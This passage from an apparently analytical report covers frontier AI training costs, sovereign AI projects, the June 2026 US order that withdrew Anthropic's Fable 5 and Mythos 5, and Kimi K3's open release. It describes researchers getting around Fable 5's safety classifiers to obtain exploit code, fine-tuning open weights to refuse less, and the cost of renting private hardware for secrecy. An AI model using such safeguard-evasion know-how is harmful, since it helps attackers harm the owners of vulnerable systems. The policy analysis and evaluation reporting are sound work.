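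The true figure may be lower. Large 4 has about 1 trillion weights but uses about 50 billion for each token, so the estimated compute would be enough to train it on nearly 90 trillion tokens, four times as many as Meta used for Llama 4 Maverick. Training it on Maverick's 22 trillion tokens would take about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Grok 4's training run, more than a year earlier, was between 19 and 76 times as large, depending on which estimate for Large 4 is used.

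Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 to customers on 6 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by the end of the month. *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the date as 27 October. Mistral released the weights on 29 October, within its own deadline, after three more weeks of reinforcement learning. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, anyone may download and adapt the model, but a company needs a commercial licence to sell access to it. The examples in the model's documentation run it on eight graphics processors.

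Mistral published these comparisons with leading Chinese open-weight models when it released the weights. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Mistral Large 4 | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes that a project's maintainer would accept (FrontierCode 2.0) | 19.7 | 17.8 | 17.3 | 19.3 |
| Working in a computer terminal (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 41 | 40 | 21 | 31 |
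| Finding, reproducing and repairing software flaws (Artificial Analysis Cyber Index) | 51 | 36 | 41 | 57 |

Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding. It leads by a very small margin on two of three tests, but both DeepSeek's model and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro did better on the third. Mistral also claims the highest score of any Western open-weight model on Artificial Analysis' general Intelligence Index, though its own documentation puts Chinese open models ahead.

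In blind comparisons of code, also published by Mistral, graders preferred Large 4 to each of the three Chinese models in the table, but preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 in 78% of cases. Mistral has therefore roughly caught up with the open-weight leaders in coding but remains well behind the best closed models.

### Why €3 billion is not enough

OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026 uses up the equivalent of Mistral's record funding round in less than four weeks.

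The round would not comfortably cover the cost of one large model either. Including experiments and failed runs in the proportions that Denain and Wu found, a project on the scale of Grok 4 would cost between $2.2 billion and $5.1 billion before salaries and data. Better methods have probably cut the cost of matching Grok 4 to under a third of that. But Grok 4 dates from July 2025, and the leading developers have since used the same improvements to build better models.

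Costs at the frontier also keep rising. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the growth at two to three and a half times a year, or 8 to 43 times over three years. A company can't keep up by occasionally raising €3 billion. Its revenue would have to grow about as fast as the leaders' spending, and Mistral starts from a much smaller base. Mistral plans to have a gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030, according to IO+. Meta's single new data centre drew about that much when it trained Muse Wonder in 2026.

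Mistral could save money by building its business on Chinese open models, some of which already run on its infrastructure. Mensch thinks this would be risky in the long run because nobody outside China knows when the next version will come, and Beijing might restrict exports, according to The Paypers' *Mistral raises EUR 3 billion, reaches EUR 21 billion valuation*. His customers want to know they will have a better model in a year, and he says Mistral can guarantee that only if it keeps training its own.

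But Mistral still needs Nvidia's chips. The United States has so far let it buy them, and even the Biden administration's broad licensing rule of January 2025 made exceptions for France and other close allies. A later administration could be less generous. The US government's order in June 2026 to withdraw Anthropic's best models from foreign users made European customers more aware of this kind of risk. Mistral's two most important industrial investors, ASML and Samsung, sell things that chipmakers can hardly do without, but neither sells a substitute for Nvidia's processors. Their stakes in Mistral also give it no control over ASML's machines or Samsung's memory.

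### What other governments build

Governments have similar worries about depending on foreign suppliers, and many now pay for AI projects of their own. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index that the think tank CNAS updated in August 2026, lists 185 such projects outside the United States and China. A project counts if a government backs it with substantial public money and ties it to national strategic interests. Most of the projects build data centres or provide access to computing power, and about a third concern models.

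Of roughly 63 model projects, 21 train a model from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. Another 25 name the existing model they start from, and about 17 do neither. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) puts the from-scratch share at about 40%, slightly higher than these counts imply, perhaps because it defines a model project more narrowly.

Most of the 25 projects that name a starting point fine-tune a foreign open-weight model. Fourteen of them use Meta's Llama, and Mistral's and Google's models are the next most common. Almost no projects used Chinese models before 2025, but projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates now use Alibaba's Qwen. Kazakhstan built its national model with direct help from the Chinese company 01.AI.

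Governments that train models from scratch often do so because they fear that a foreign supplier might cut them off. CNAS finds that all of these models are far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. They can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, which Switzerland trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents, and the fine-tuned model did this better than one of Meta's Llama 4 models. A canton that wants to keep its documents in-house may reasonably accept a weaker model.

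In South Korea, for example, a group of companies and universities led by SK Telecom built A.X K1 under a government programme and released it with open weights. The model has 519 billion weights, uses 33 billion of them for each token and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. These figures imply about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, a tenth of GPT-4's and 0.4% of Grok 4's.

CNAS reports that SK Telecom used 1,024 Nvidia H200s at first and 1,536 later, over about 73 days. That is between 1.8 million and 2.7 million chip-hours. The government and the company haven't disclosed the budget, but at $2 per chip-hour, the computing would cost between $3.6 million and $5.4 million. Buying the 1,536 chips would cost about $60 million, assuming $300,000 per eight-chip server. Experiments, data and staff would add to either figure, but a smaller state can afford a project like this.

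South Korean companies make much of the fast memory that Nvidia's chips use, and one member of the group, Rebellions, designs AI chips itself. SK Telecom still trained the model on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia also supplies 45% of the infrastructure projects in the index. A government that builds a national data centre to escape American cloud companies may therefore still depend on an American chip supplier.

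A large budget doesn't necessarily buy a large cluster. Abu Dhabi's government cloud has a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about as many as Mistral used for Large 4. That is nearly $900,000 per chip, many times what a chip costs, so most of the money presumably goes on buildings, services and running costs. Few countries can spend this much. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment in the index, and outside the ten biggest spenders a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. These totals combine money already spent with announced investments that may never be made.

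### Who is priced out

No law forbids Mistral or SK Telecom from training a bigger model. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models that take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, including testing for serious risks and reporting serious incidents. Large 4 may or may not exceed that threshold, since the two estimates of its training compute are 6.6 × 10²⁴ and 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Complying takes time and lawyers' fees, but this burden is small compared with the price of the compute.

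Cost is a weaker barrier than a refusal to sell, because an actor can decide to pay. France and South Korea could each find $5 billion to train one model, but they would then need more money for the next one, while their companies could rent a better model from an American developer. So far both governments have judged such a project a poor use of public money. A war or a long loss of access to American models might change their minds, but they would then depend on Nvidia being willing and able to supply the chips.

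High costs therefore keep lawful companies and friendly governments away from the frontier. Threat models for AI misuse rarely include these actors and usually cover terrorists, criminals or hostile states. Mistral, which supplies Airbus and HSBC, was founded to train frontier models but can't afford to. Criminals can't afford frontier training either, but they rarely need it.

Lawful developers can still contribute to harm. A smaller state may put its model to military use, and anyone can download the weights a company publishes. Mistral's Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests in the company's own tests, but a user with the weights can train the model to refuse less. For now, its release probably adds little to this danger, because DeepSeek and Xiaomi already offer open models that score higher on the Cyber Index. The risk would be greater if a company like Mistral could afford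 to train the most capable model and then published it.

The best reason to welcome high costs is that they keep the number of frontier developers small. Governments then have fewer sites to inspect, fewer companies need to agree on safety rules, and a dangerous model could leak from fewer places. Suppose each developer independently has a 5% chance a year of losing control of such a model. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 23% with five developers (1 − 0.95⁵) and 64% with 20.

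The calculation assumes that all developers are equally careful, but high costs filter developers by wealth, so they would exclude a cautious company in Paris and admit a reckless one with a rich owner. Having few developers also helps only if someone can oversee all of them, and the frontier companies are in two rival countries, neither of which lets the other inspect its laboratories. A small number of frontier developers also does not limit how many companies release models slightly behind the frontier, and those models may be good enough for most crimes.

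Concentration also gives a few companies, and the two governments with authority over them, power over everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. They argue that access to the best models is becoming part of a country's defence against cyberattacks, and that the producing state can withdraw that access within days, even from allies. They add that this danger is mostly in the future because basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. A country that patches its systems is probably safer today than one that spends the same money on a national model. But dependence on foreign models will matter more if attackers' models keep improving.

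The argument about power seems stronger than the argument about oversight, at least for now. High costs have already concentrated the technology, but oversight, which was supposed to become easier, is still largely voluntary. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that most states seek negotiated guarantees of access, domestic hardware for running models, open-weight models as a reserve, and regional projects that pool resources, rather than try to match the leaders. Pooling would help, though perhaps less than its supporters hope. Ten countries with $300 million each would have $3 billion, slightly less than Mistral raised in September.

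## The June 2026 US order on Claude models: cutting off hosted access

Companies and governments that can't train a frontier model usually rent one. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two of Anthropic's models, and for about 18 days ordinary customers could not use them anywhere in the world.

### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work, under its Project Glasswing programme.

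Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, by then the former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

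At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

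Formally, the letter only required Anthropic to apply for licences. But the requirement took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

On 26 June, after two weeks of almost daily talks, Lutnick allowed a list of named organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence. He also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic described the listed organisations as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The controls on Fable 5 remained. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

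On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts harmless programming work more often.

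### The disputed reasons

Lutnick wrote that there was a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but he did not explain how. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness.

The two sides disagreed about how serious that weakness was. Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic tested other models on the same material and found that several weaker ones, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but a security researcher quoted in R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* gives it some outside support. The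 researcher reviewed the findings and thought the Amazon team had asked only what "normal defenders would ask AI".

Officials may have worried less about these flaws than about what someone might find next. Anthropic expects that people will eventually discover universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of forbidden behaviour at once. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 might give any customer something close to Mythos 5. A China-linked group had also reportedly gained access to Mythos, but Tech Policy Press' *Did the US government just set an AI export precedent* notes that the report rests on a single source.

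Politics may also have played a part. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. But Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. OpenAI did this at the government's request, without a formal order, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company.

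### Whether access is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers that Commerce cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS, its export control bureau, tell a company by letter that it needs a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. These letters avoid the public consultation that a new rule normally requires, and BIS had already used them to block chip sales.

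*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control: the model weights, particular answers, and use of the running model. The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer sends a prompt, so a control on them would mainly affect foreign employees. Particular answers might also count as technology if they contain information needed to build something already controlled, such as hacking tools. That would cover only dangerous answers, whereas Lutnick's order covered all use of the running model by foreigners, which is the hardest of the three to justify as an export.

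BIS had treated software much as it treated rented chips. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it advised that remote use is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to cover remote access, but it was not yet law when Lutnick wrote.

The government could reply that a customer can extract a model's abilities by distillation, so giving access amounts to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on this. Under export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code (the form a computer runs) doesn't count as an export, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The military intelligence regulation also names specific countries, while the order applied equally to a Canadian and a Russian.

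No court has settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June because it had lost access to Fable 5. It dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

### The control on model weights

The United States already had a rule covering models, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and which was never enforced. The rule is best known for limiting chips, but it also created a category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is roughly five times the compute used to train GPT-4 and a fifth of that used for Grok 4, and it would cost about $140 million in chip time at the prices in the first section. The category left out open-weight models, which anyone could already download.

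The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule, but the category stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when the interim final rule on chips and data centres removed it, according to Holland & Knight. During the June dispute, the government therefore chose not to use its published control on weights and instead imposed a broader control on access through a private letter.

Enforcing the rule on weights would not have affected people who used Fable 5 through an account. It could have stopped a company from placing its model in a foreign data centre without permission, but thieves would have ignored the licence requirement. Removing the rule also leaves intact the powers that Lutnick cited in June, so Commerce could still send another such letter.

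### A faster barrier than chips

Woodward and Rogoyski apply an idea from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who studied how states use their central position in financial and communications networks. Such a state can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. A hosted model allows both. For Fable 5, Anthropic kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass its safeguards.

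A chip ban affects future deliveries. Nvidia A100s already in China kept working after October 2022, and a buyer with a stockpile could carry on for years. Customers can't stockpile hosted access, because they never hold the model. Anthropic cut off access worldwide in an evening, including for customers who reached Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic and not on the cloud companies. Anthropic restored access about a day after Lutnick's final letter, although the cloud services took longer.

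An order of this kind is tempting because a government can impose it quickly and reverse it just as quickly. By contrast, a country that has lost its chip supply may spend billions on its own factories before the policy changes. But a quick order can also be badly targeted. A chip exporter at least has a delivery address, whereas Anthropic did not know the nationalities of most of its hundreds of millions of users. If developers respond by checking identity more carefully, a future order could cut off one country while everyone else kept access. That would make the chokepoint less disruptive to use, and governments would probably use it more often.

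None of this affects a model whose weights are already public. Someone who had downloaded Kimi K2.7 before 12 June could run it as before.

### Who lost access, and for how long

The order disrupted lawful users most. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, counts 18 days without the models. Some businesses had built them into their daily work and, Woodward and Rogoyski write, had to stop in the middle of tasks. American customers had the same outage, although the order didn't restrict them. The approved US organisations got permission to use Mythos 5 after two weeks. Foreign partners in Project Glasswing probably waited longer, because Anthropic was still arranging their access with the government on 30 June.

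The order made no exception for allied governments, including Britain's, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. The order came up at the G7 summit in France that week. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset".

Individuals who wanted to misuse Fable 5 also lost access to it, but they could switch to Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or a downloaded model. If Anthropic's tests are right, any of those would have worked on the flaws in the Amazon report. Someone with a much better jailbreak for Fable 5 would have lost more, but Anthropic says nobody had found one. For most people seeking to misuse the model, then, the order caused a short delay at most.

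Chinese laboratories had their own models and kept using them. The order may have limited their ability to distill Claude models. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable 5's answers, as US agencies allege, the outage blocked its access to Fable 5 for about half of the 37 days between the two models' releases, though Moonshot could still query other American models. A state without a strong laboratory, such as Iran, had fewer alternatives, but it could still download Chinese models or open accounts for other American ones.

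### Time for defenders, at a cost to allies

The best case for such an order starts with models that can find serious flaws in widely used software. If defenders have such a model first, they can repair the flaws before attackers learn of them. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) describes defenders eager to use Mythos this way. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in the database program SQLite that had been known only to attackers, and developers repaired it before anyone exploited it.

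But for its first two weeks the June order cut off defenders' access to Mythos 5 as well. More than 80 security executives and experts protested to the government on 14 June. The arrangement of 26 June made more sense, since it gave the stronger model to people who protect important systems and made everyone else wait. Even so, 18 days is not long to repair the world's software, and Woodward and Rogoyski think AI may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. The pause was more useful for repairing Fable 5's safeguards, because only one company had to act.

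A developer can close the accounts it catches misusing a model, but an order that shuts off access for everyone can also stop misusers nobody has identified. This benefit is hard to measure, and the order also cuts off a very large number of innocent customers. The benefit is largest when the model can do something that no available substitute can, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether this was the case.

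Woodward and Rogoyski mainly object that the United States weakened its allies' defences. They argue that attackers will get strong models anyway, through open weights or disguised accounts, so a country that loses access can face AI-assisted attacks without equivalent tools of its own. The damage in June was probably modest, because older models remained available and much defensive work, such as sorting through security logs, doesn't need the best model. A year-long cut-off would do more damage.

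They also expect repeated cut-offs to drive customers away. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe, despite decades of alliance with the United States, built its own system, Galileo. With AI, a replacement is already on sale. Gordon (2026) reports that a million tokens of output cost $50 from Fable 5 and $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a weaker Chinese open-weight model. That difference existed before the order and probably matters more to most buyers than an 18-day outage. But the order gave hospitals and ministries that need uninterrupted service a reason to switch besides price.

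Woodward and Rogoyski concede that June may prove an exception, but they expect governments to reuse a tool once they have tried it. They accept some controls, but want producer states to publish their criteria and to keep access open for allied security agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, even when the public loses it. If such a scheme had existed in June, Britain's cyber defenders might have kept Mythos 5 while Anthropic repaired Fable 5. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that government should be able to block a dangerous model, with protection against arbitrary decisions.

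Countries that don't trust such promises can keep open-weight models in reserve. Woodward and Rogoyski advise them to store the weights themselves instead of relying on a hosted copy, because a government can close a distribution site as easily as an account. In July, reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models led an association of American start-ups to protest on behalf of 179 founders and companies. Such a restriction could stop American companies from hosting the models.

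## Kimi K3: what a downloadable model gives individuals and criminal groups

On 16 July 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic restored Fable 5, Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Lv (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that it met that deadline. Once the weights were public, nobody could withdraw K3 as Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5. K3 shows how far the need for compute still stops individuals and criminal groups once someone else has paid for the training.

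### A free copy of an expensive model

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Moonshot AI's model documentation, *Kimi K3*. Most of them belong to 896 small networks called experts. The model uses only 16 experts for each token, so about 104 billion weights are active at a time.

If Moonshot trained K3 on at least as many tokens as K2 (15.5 trillion), the final run took at least 6 × 104 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 10²⁵ FLOP. A person who downloads K3 doesn't pay to develop it. The final run would cost about $14 million at the first section's prices, or $60 million to $145 million with experiments and failed runs in the proportions that Denain and Wu found.

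On Moonshot's own tests, K3 came close to the best American models of that month. It scored 88.3% on a test of work in a computer terminal, against 88.0% for Fable 5 and 88.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On a software engineering test called DeepSWE, it scored 67.5%, against 70% for Fable 5 and 73% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Under K3's licence, a company that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million in a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). This might hold back a large cloud company, but a criminal can ignore it. On the day Moonshot published the weights, seven companies were offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Someone who loses an account with one of these companies can try the others.

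### What British and American testers found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how well K3 could hack before its weights were public. They published the results on 23 July and updated them in August (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026).

ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. It measures how far the model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack, from early stages such as crashing the program to the last stage, arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. K3 scored 32%, and the previous best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, scored 24%.

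K3 didn't reach code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20. That gap is far too large to be chance, but K3's true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, so it might occasionally succeed on similar flaws.

The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once, while the two strongest closed models did so six and seven times.

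K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The one success still shows that K3 can sometimes carry out a long attack without human help, which until recently only a few closed models could do.

### Caveats on both sides

The simulated network is easier to attack than a real one. Nobody defends it, setting off alarms has no consequences for the attacker, and its designers built in a route through it. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker has to get first. AISI and CAISI therefore conclude only that K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it has that access.

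The assessment is also preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited the tests the two institutes could run, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench. An attacker who spent time adapting the downloaded model might get better results from it than the testers did.

The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do, but ordinary customers get the models with safeguards on. In Moonshot's in-house coding test, which includes some security tasks, Fable 5's safeguards diverted or refused 14 of the 80 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's refused ten. In the official assessment, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either exploits or network attacks. Someone who can't get round a closed model's safeguards may therefore find K3 more useful for an attack, even though it is less capable.

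A user with the weights can train an open model to refuse less, as with Mistral's Large 4, but may not need to. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task in the tests for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the testers simply asked again.

Repeated attempts are cheap too. At K3's listed prices, an attempt that uses 100 million tokens costs about $300 if nearly all of them are input, and less if the provider discounts text it has already processed. An individual with $10,000 could pay for about 33 attempts at a network like the simulated one. If each had a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success. But real attempts are not independent, because a company that notices one attempt will probably make the next harder. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite a finding by Britain's National Cyber Security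 Centre that current models' attacks are noisy and fairly easy to detect.

### Fitting the weights into memory

An individual can store K3 on a cheap hard drive, but running it at a useful speed requires holding all 2.8 trillion weights in fast memory. K3 uses only 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so it does only about as much arithmetic as a model with 104 billion weights. But the next token may need different experts, so all 896 have to stay in memory.

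At four bits, or half a byte, per weight, the total is

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model's 1,400 gigabytes of weights alone would need 18 of these chips, leaving almost no memory for the text the model is working on.

Developers release most models with more than four bits per weight, and users then compress them to save memory. Moonshot has already done this compression by training K3 to work with four-bit experts. Runpod, a company that rents out chips, explains that other parts of the model still use 16 bits, which brings the download to 1.56 terabytes, an amount that would fill the memory of 20 H100s.

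In practice, running Kimi K3 takes 32 chips. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) describes how the cloud company got the model running the day after its release. The software splits every layer evenly across the chips, so the number of chips must divide both 96 and 7,168, two of the model's internal dimensions. The largest number that does is 32. With 16, the next largest, each 80-gigabyte chip would have to hold about 98 gigabytes.

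Newer chips have more memory, so fewer are needed to run Kimi K3. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of a widely used program for running models, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300s or eight of AMD's MI355Xs. Eight B300s have 2.3 terabytes of memory in total, while eight of the slightly older B200s have 1.54 terabytes, just short of what the model needs.

### Buying and renting the hardware

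A single H100 costs $25,000 to $35,000 without a server, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026). Rental prices vary more. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) gives a range of about $2 to $12 an hour and cites a median of $3.39. Amazon charges $5.97 an hour for capacity that customers reserve and pay for in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). The table uses $2 and $3.39 an hour for H100s, and Runpod's price for B300s.

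| Hardware | Price of the chips | Rent per hour | Rent for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 H100s, the minimum for four-bit weights alone | $450,000 to $630,000 | $36 to $61 | $26,000 to $44,000 |
| 32 H100s, as Hyperstack used | $800,000 to $1.1 million | $64 to $108 | $46,000 to $78,000 |
| 8 B300s | — | $72 | $52,000 |
| One RTX 5090 gaming card, for much smaller models | Under $2,500 | — | — |

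Hyperstack paid $64 an hour, but for spare capacity that the provider can take back when another customer wants it.

An individual with $10,000 can't buy the hardware for K3 but could rent eight B300s for 139 hours, or nearly six days. A criminal group with $1 million could rent the same eight continuously for about 19 months. Buying 32 H100s instead would use up most or all of the group's money before it paid for servers or electricity, and police could seize the chips.

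Neither individuals nor criminal groups need to rent a whole server unless they want privacy or control over the model. At $15 per million output tokens, a user would have to generate nearly 5 million tokens an hour before Runpod's server became cheaper than paying by the token. Runpod recommends its shared service, which costs a few cents per prompt, for most customers. The extra money spent on a private copy therefore mostly pays for secrecy. A careful criminal might think that worth the price, since a company that hosts the model for many customers could look at their requests.

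Smaller, compressed copies of K3 exist. Runpod mentions one of 594 gigabytes, which would just fit in the memory of eight H100s. Renting eight H100s costs about $16 an hour at the lowest price. But compression this severe usually makes the answers worse, and the chips would have little memory left for long tasks.

### Models that fit on one gaming card

Many people already own hardware that can run a model smaller than K3. In August 2025 Epoch AI calculated the largest model that would fit on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory. It reserved about 9 gigabytes for the text in progress and other needs, which left about 23 for weights. At 0.54 bytes per weight, that is enough for roughly 40 billion weights, and K3 has 70 times as many.

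Epoch then compared the best models of this size with the best models of any size. The small models reached a given level of performance 6 to 12 months later. The average lag was about seven months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and just over 12 months on a ranking based on users' votes.

A newer result suggests that the lag has stayed in that range. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 145 in February 2026 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, which combines many tests. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147 when it appeared ten months earlier. Epoch lists Qwen 3.5 Flash as a hosted version of a model with 35 billion weights, which is small enough for the card. This is only one model, its score has a wide margin of error, and a downloaded version may perform differently from the hosted one.

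Long tasks are harder to run on a gaming card because the text in progress also takes up memory. Epoch estimates that the text of a 20,000-token answer needs more than twice as much memory as the text in its main calculation, which reduces the largest model that fits to about 25 billion weights. A user can move part of a larger model into the computer's ordinary memory, but it will run much more slowly. A gaming card is probably adequate for writing fraudulent emails or short programs, and much less suitable for a 32-step attack on a network.

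### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI has also measured the lag for open-weight models of any size. From January to late May 2026, the best of them trailed the best closed models by four months on average. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open model and found the last date when no closed model had beaten its score by more than chance could plausibly explain. When Epoch instead required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months.

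Four months is less than the seven months Epoch found for Chinese models since 2023, although the best open models of 2026 are Chinese. The more lenient rule may explain part of the difference. Both figures predate K3.

Open models lag closed ones by a similar amount on hacking tasks. AISI compared the two on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code, and on simulated networks. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. On the networks it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The lag was therefore four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

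These figures describe the best open model, and others can be much further behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks, but on "The Last Ones" it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier. However, AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt cost only $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

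A lag of four to seven months gives defenders much more time to repair their systems than the 18 days of the June order did, but many organisations take even longer to replace vulnerable software.

### Why the real gap may be larger

Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and open-weight developers may do this more. Epoch AI says open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, whose questions developers haven't seen, and thinks small models are especially likely to be tuned for public tests. The 12-month lag in users' votes is consistent with such tuning, since voters ask their own questions.

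K3 is another possible example. It nearly matches Fable 5 on public coding tests but is far behind the best closed models at developing exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this weakness. Alternatively, developing exploits may be harder than most coding tasks and so show differences between models that easier tests miss.

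Epoch's index also leaves out models that developers keep to themselves or give only to selected partners. A state or a large company may therefore have access to a much better model than the best closed one in the comparison.

AISI's figures come from open models that had caught up with closed models from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen. If open models still trailed by four to seven months, an open model would have matched these two between August and November, but AISI warns against assuming that the lag held. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has since overtaken K3 on the Cyber Index, but Mistral's published comparison didn't include Mythos Preview.

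The gap between open and closed models may be smaller in practice than AISI measured. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. It also measured the closed models' abilities, and a criminal who can't get past their safeguards can't use all of those abilities.

### What compute still denies a small actor

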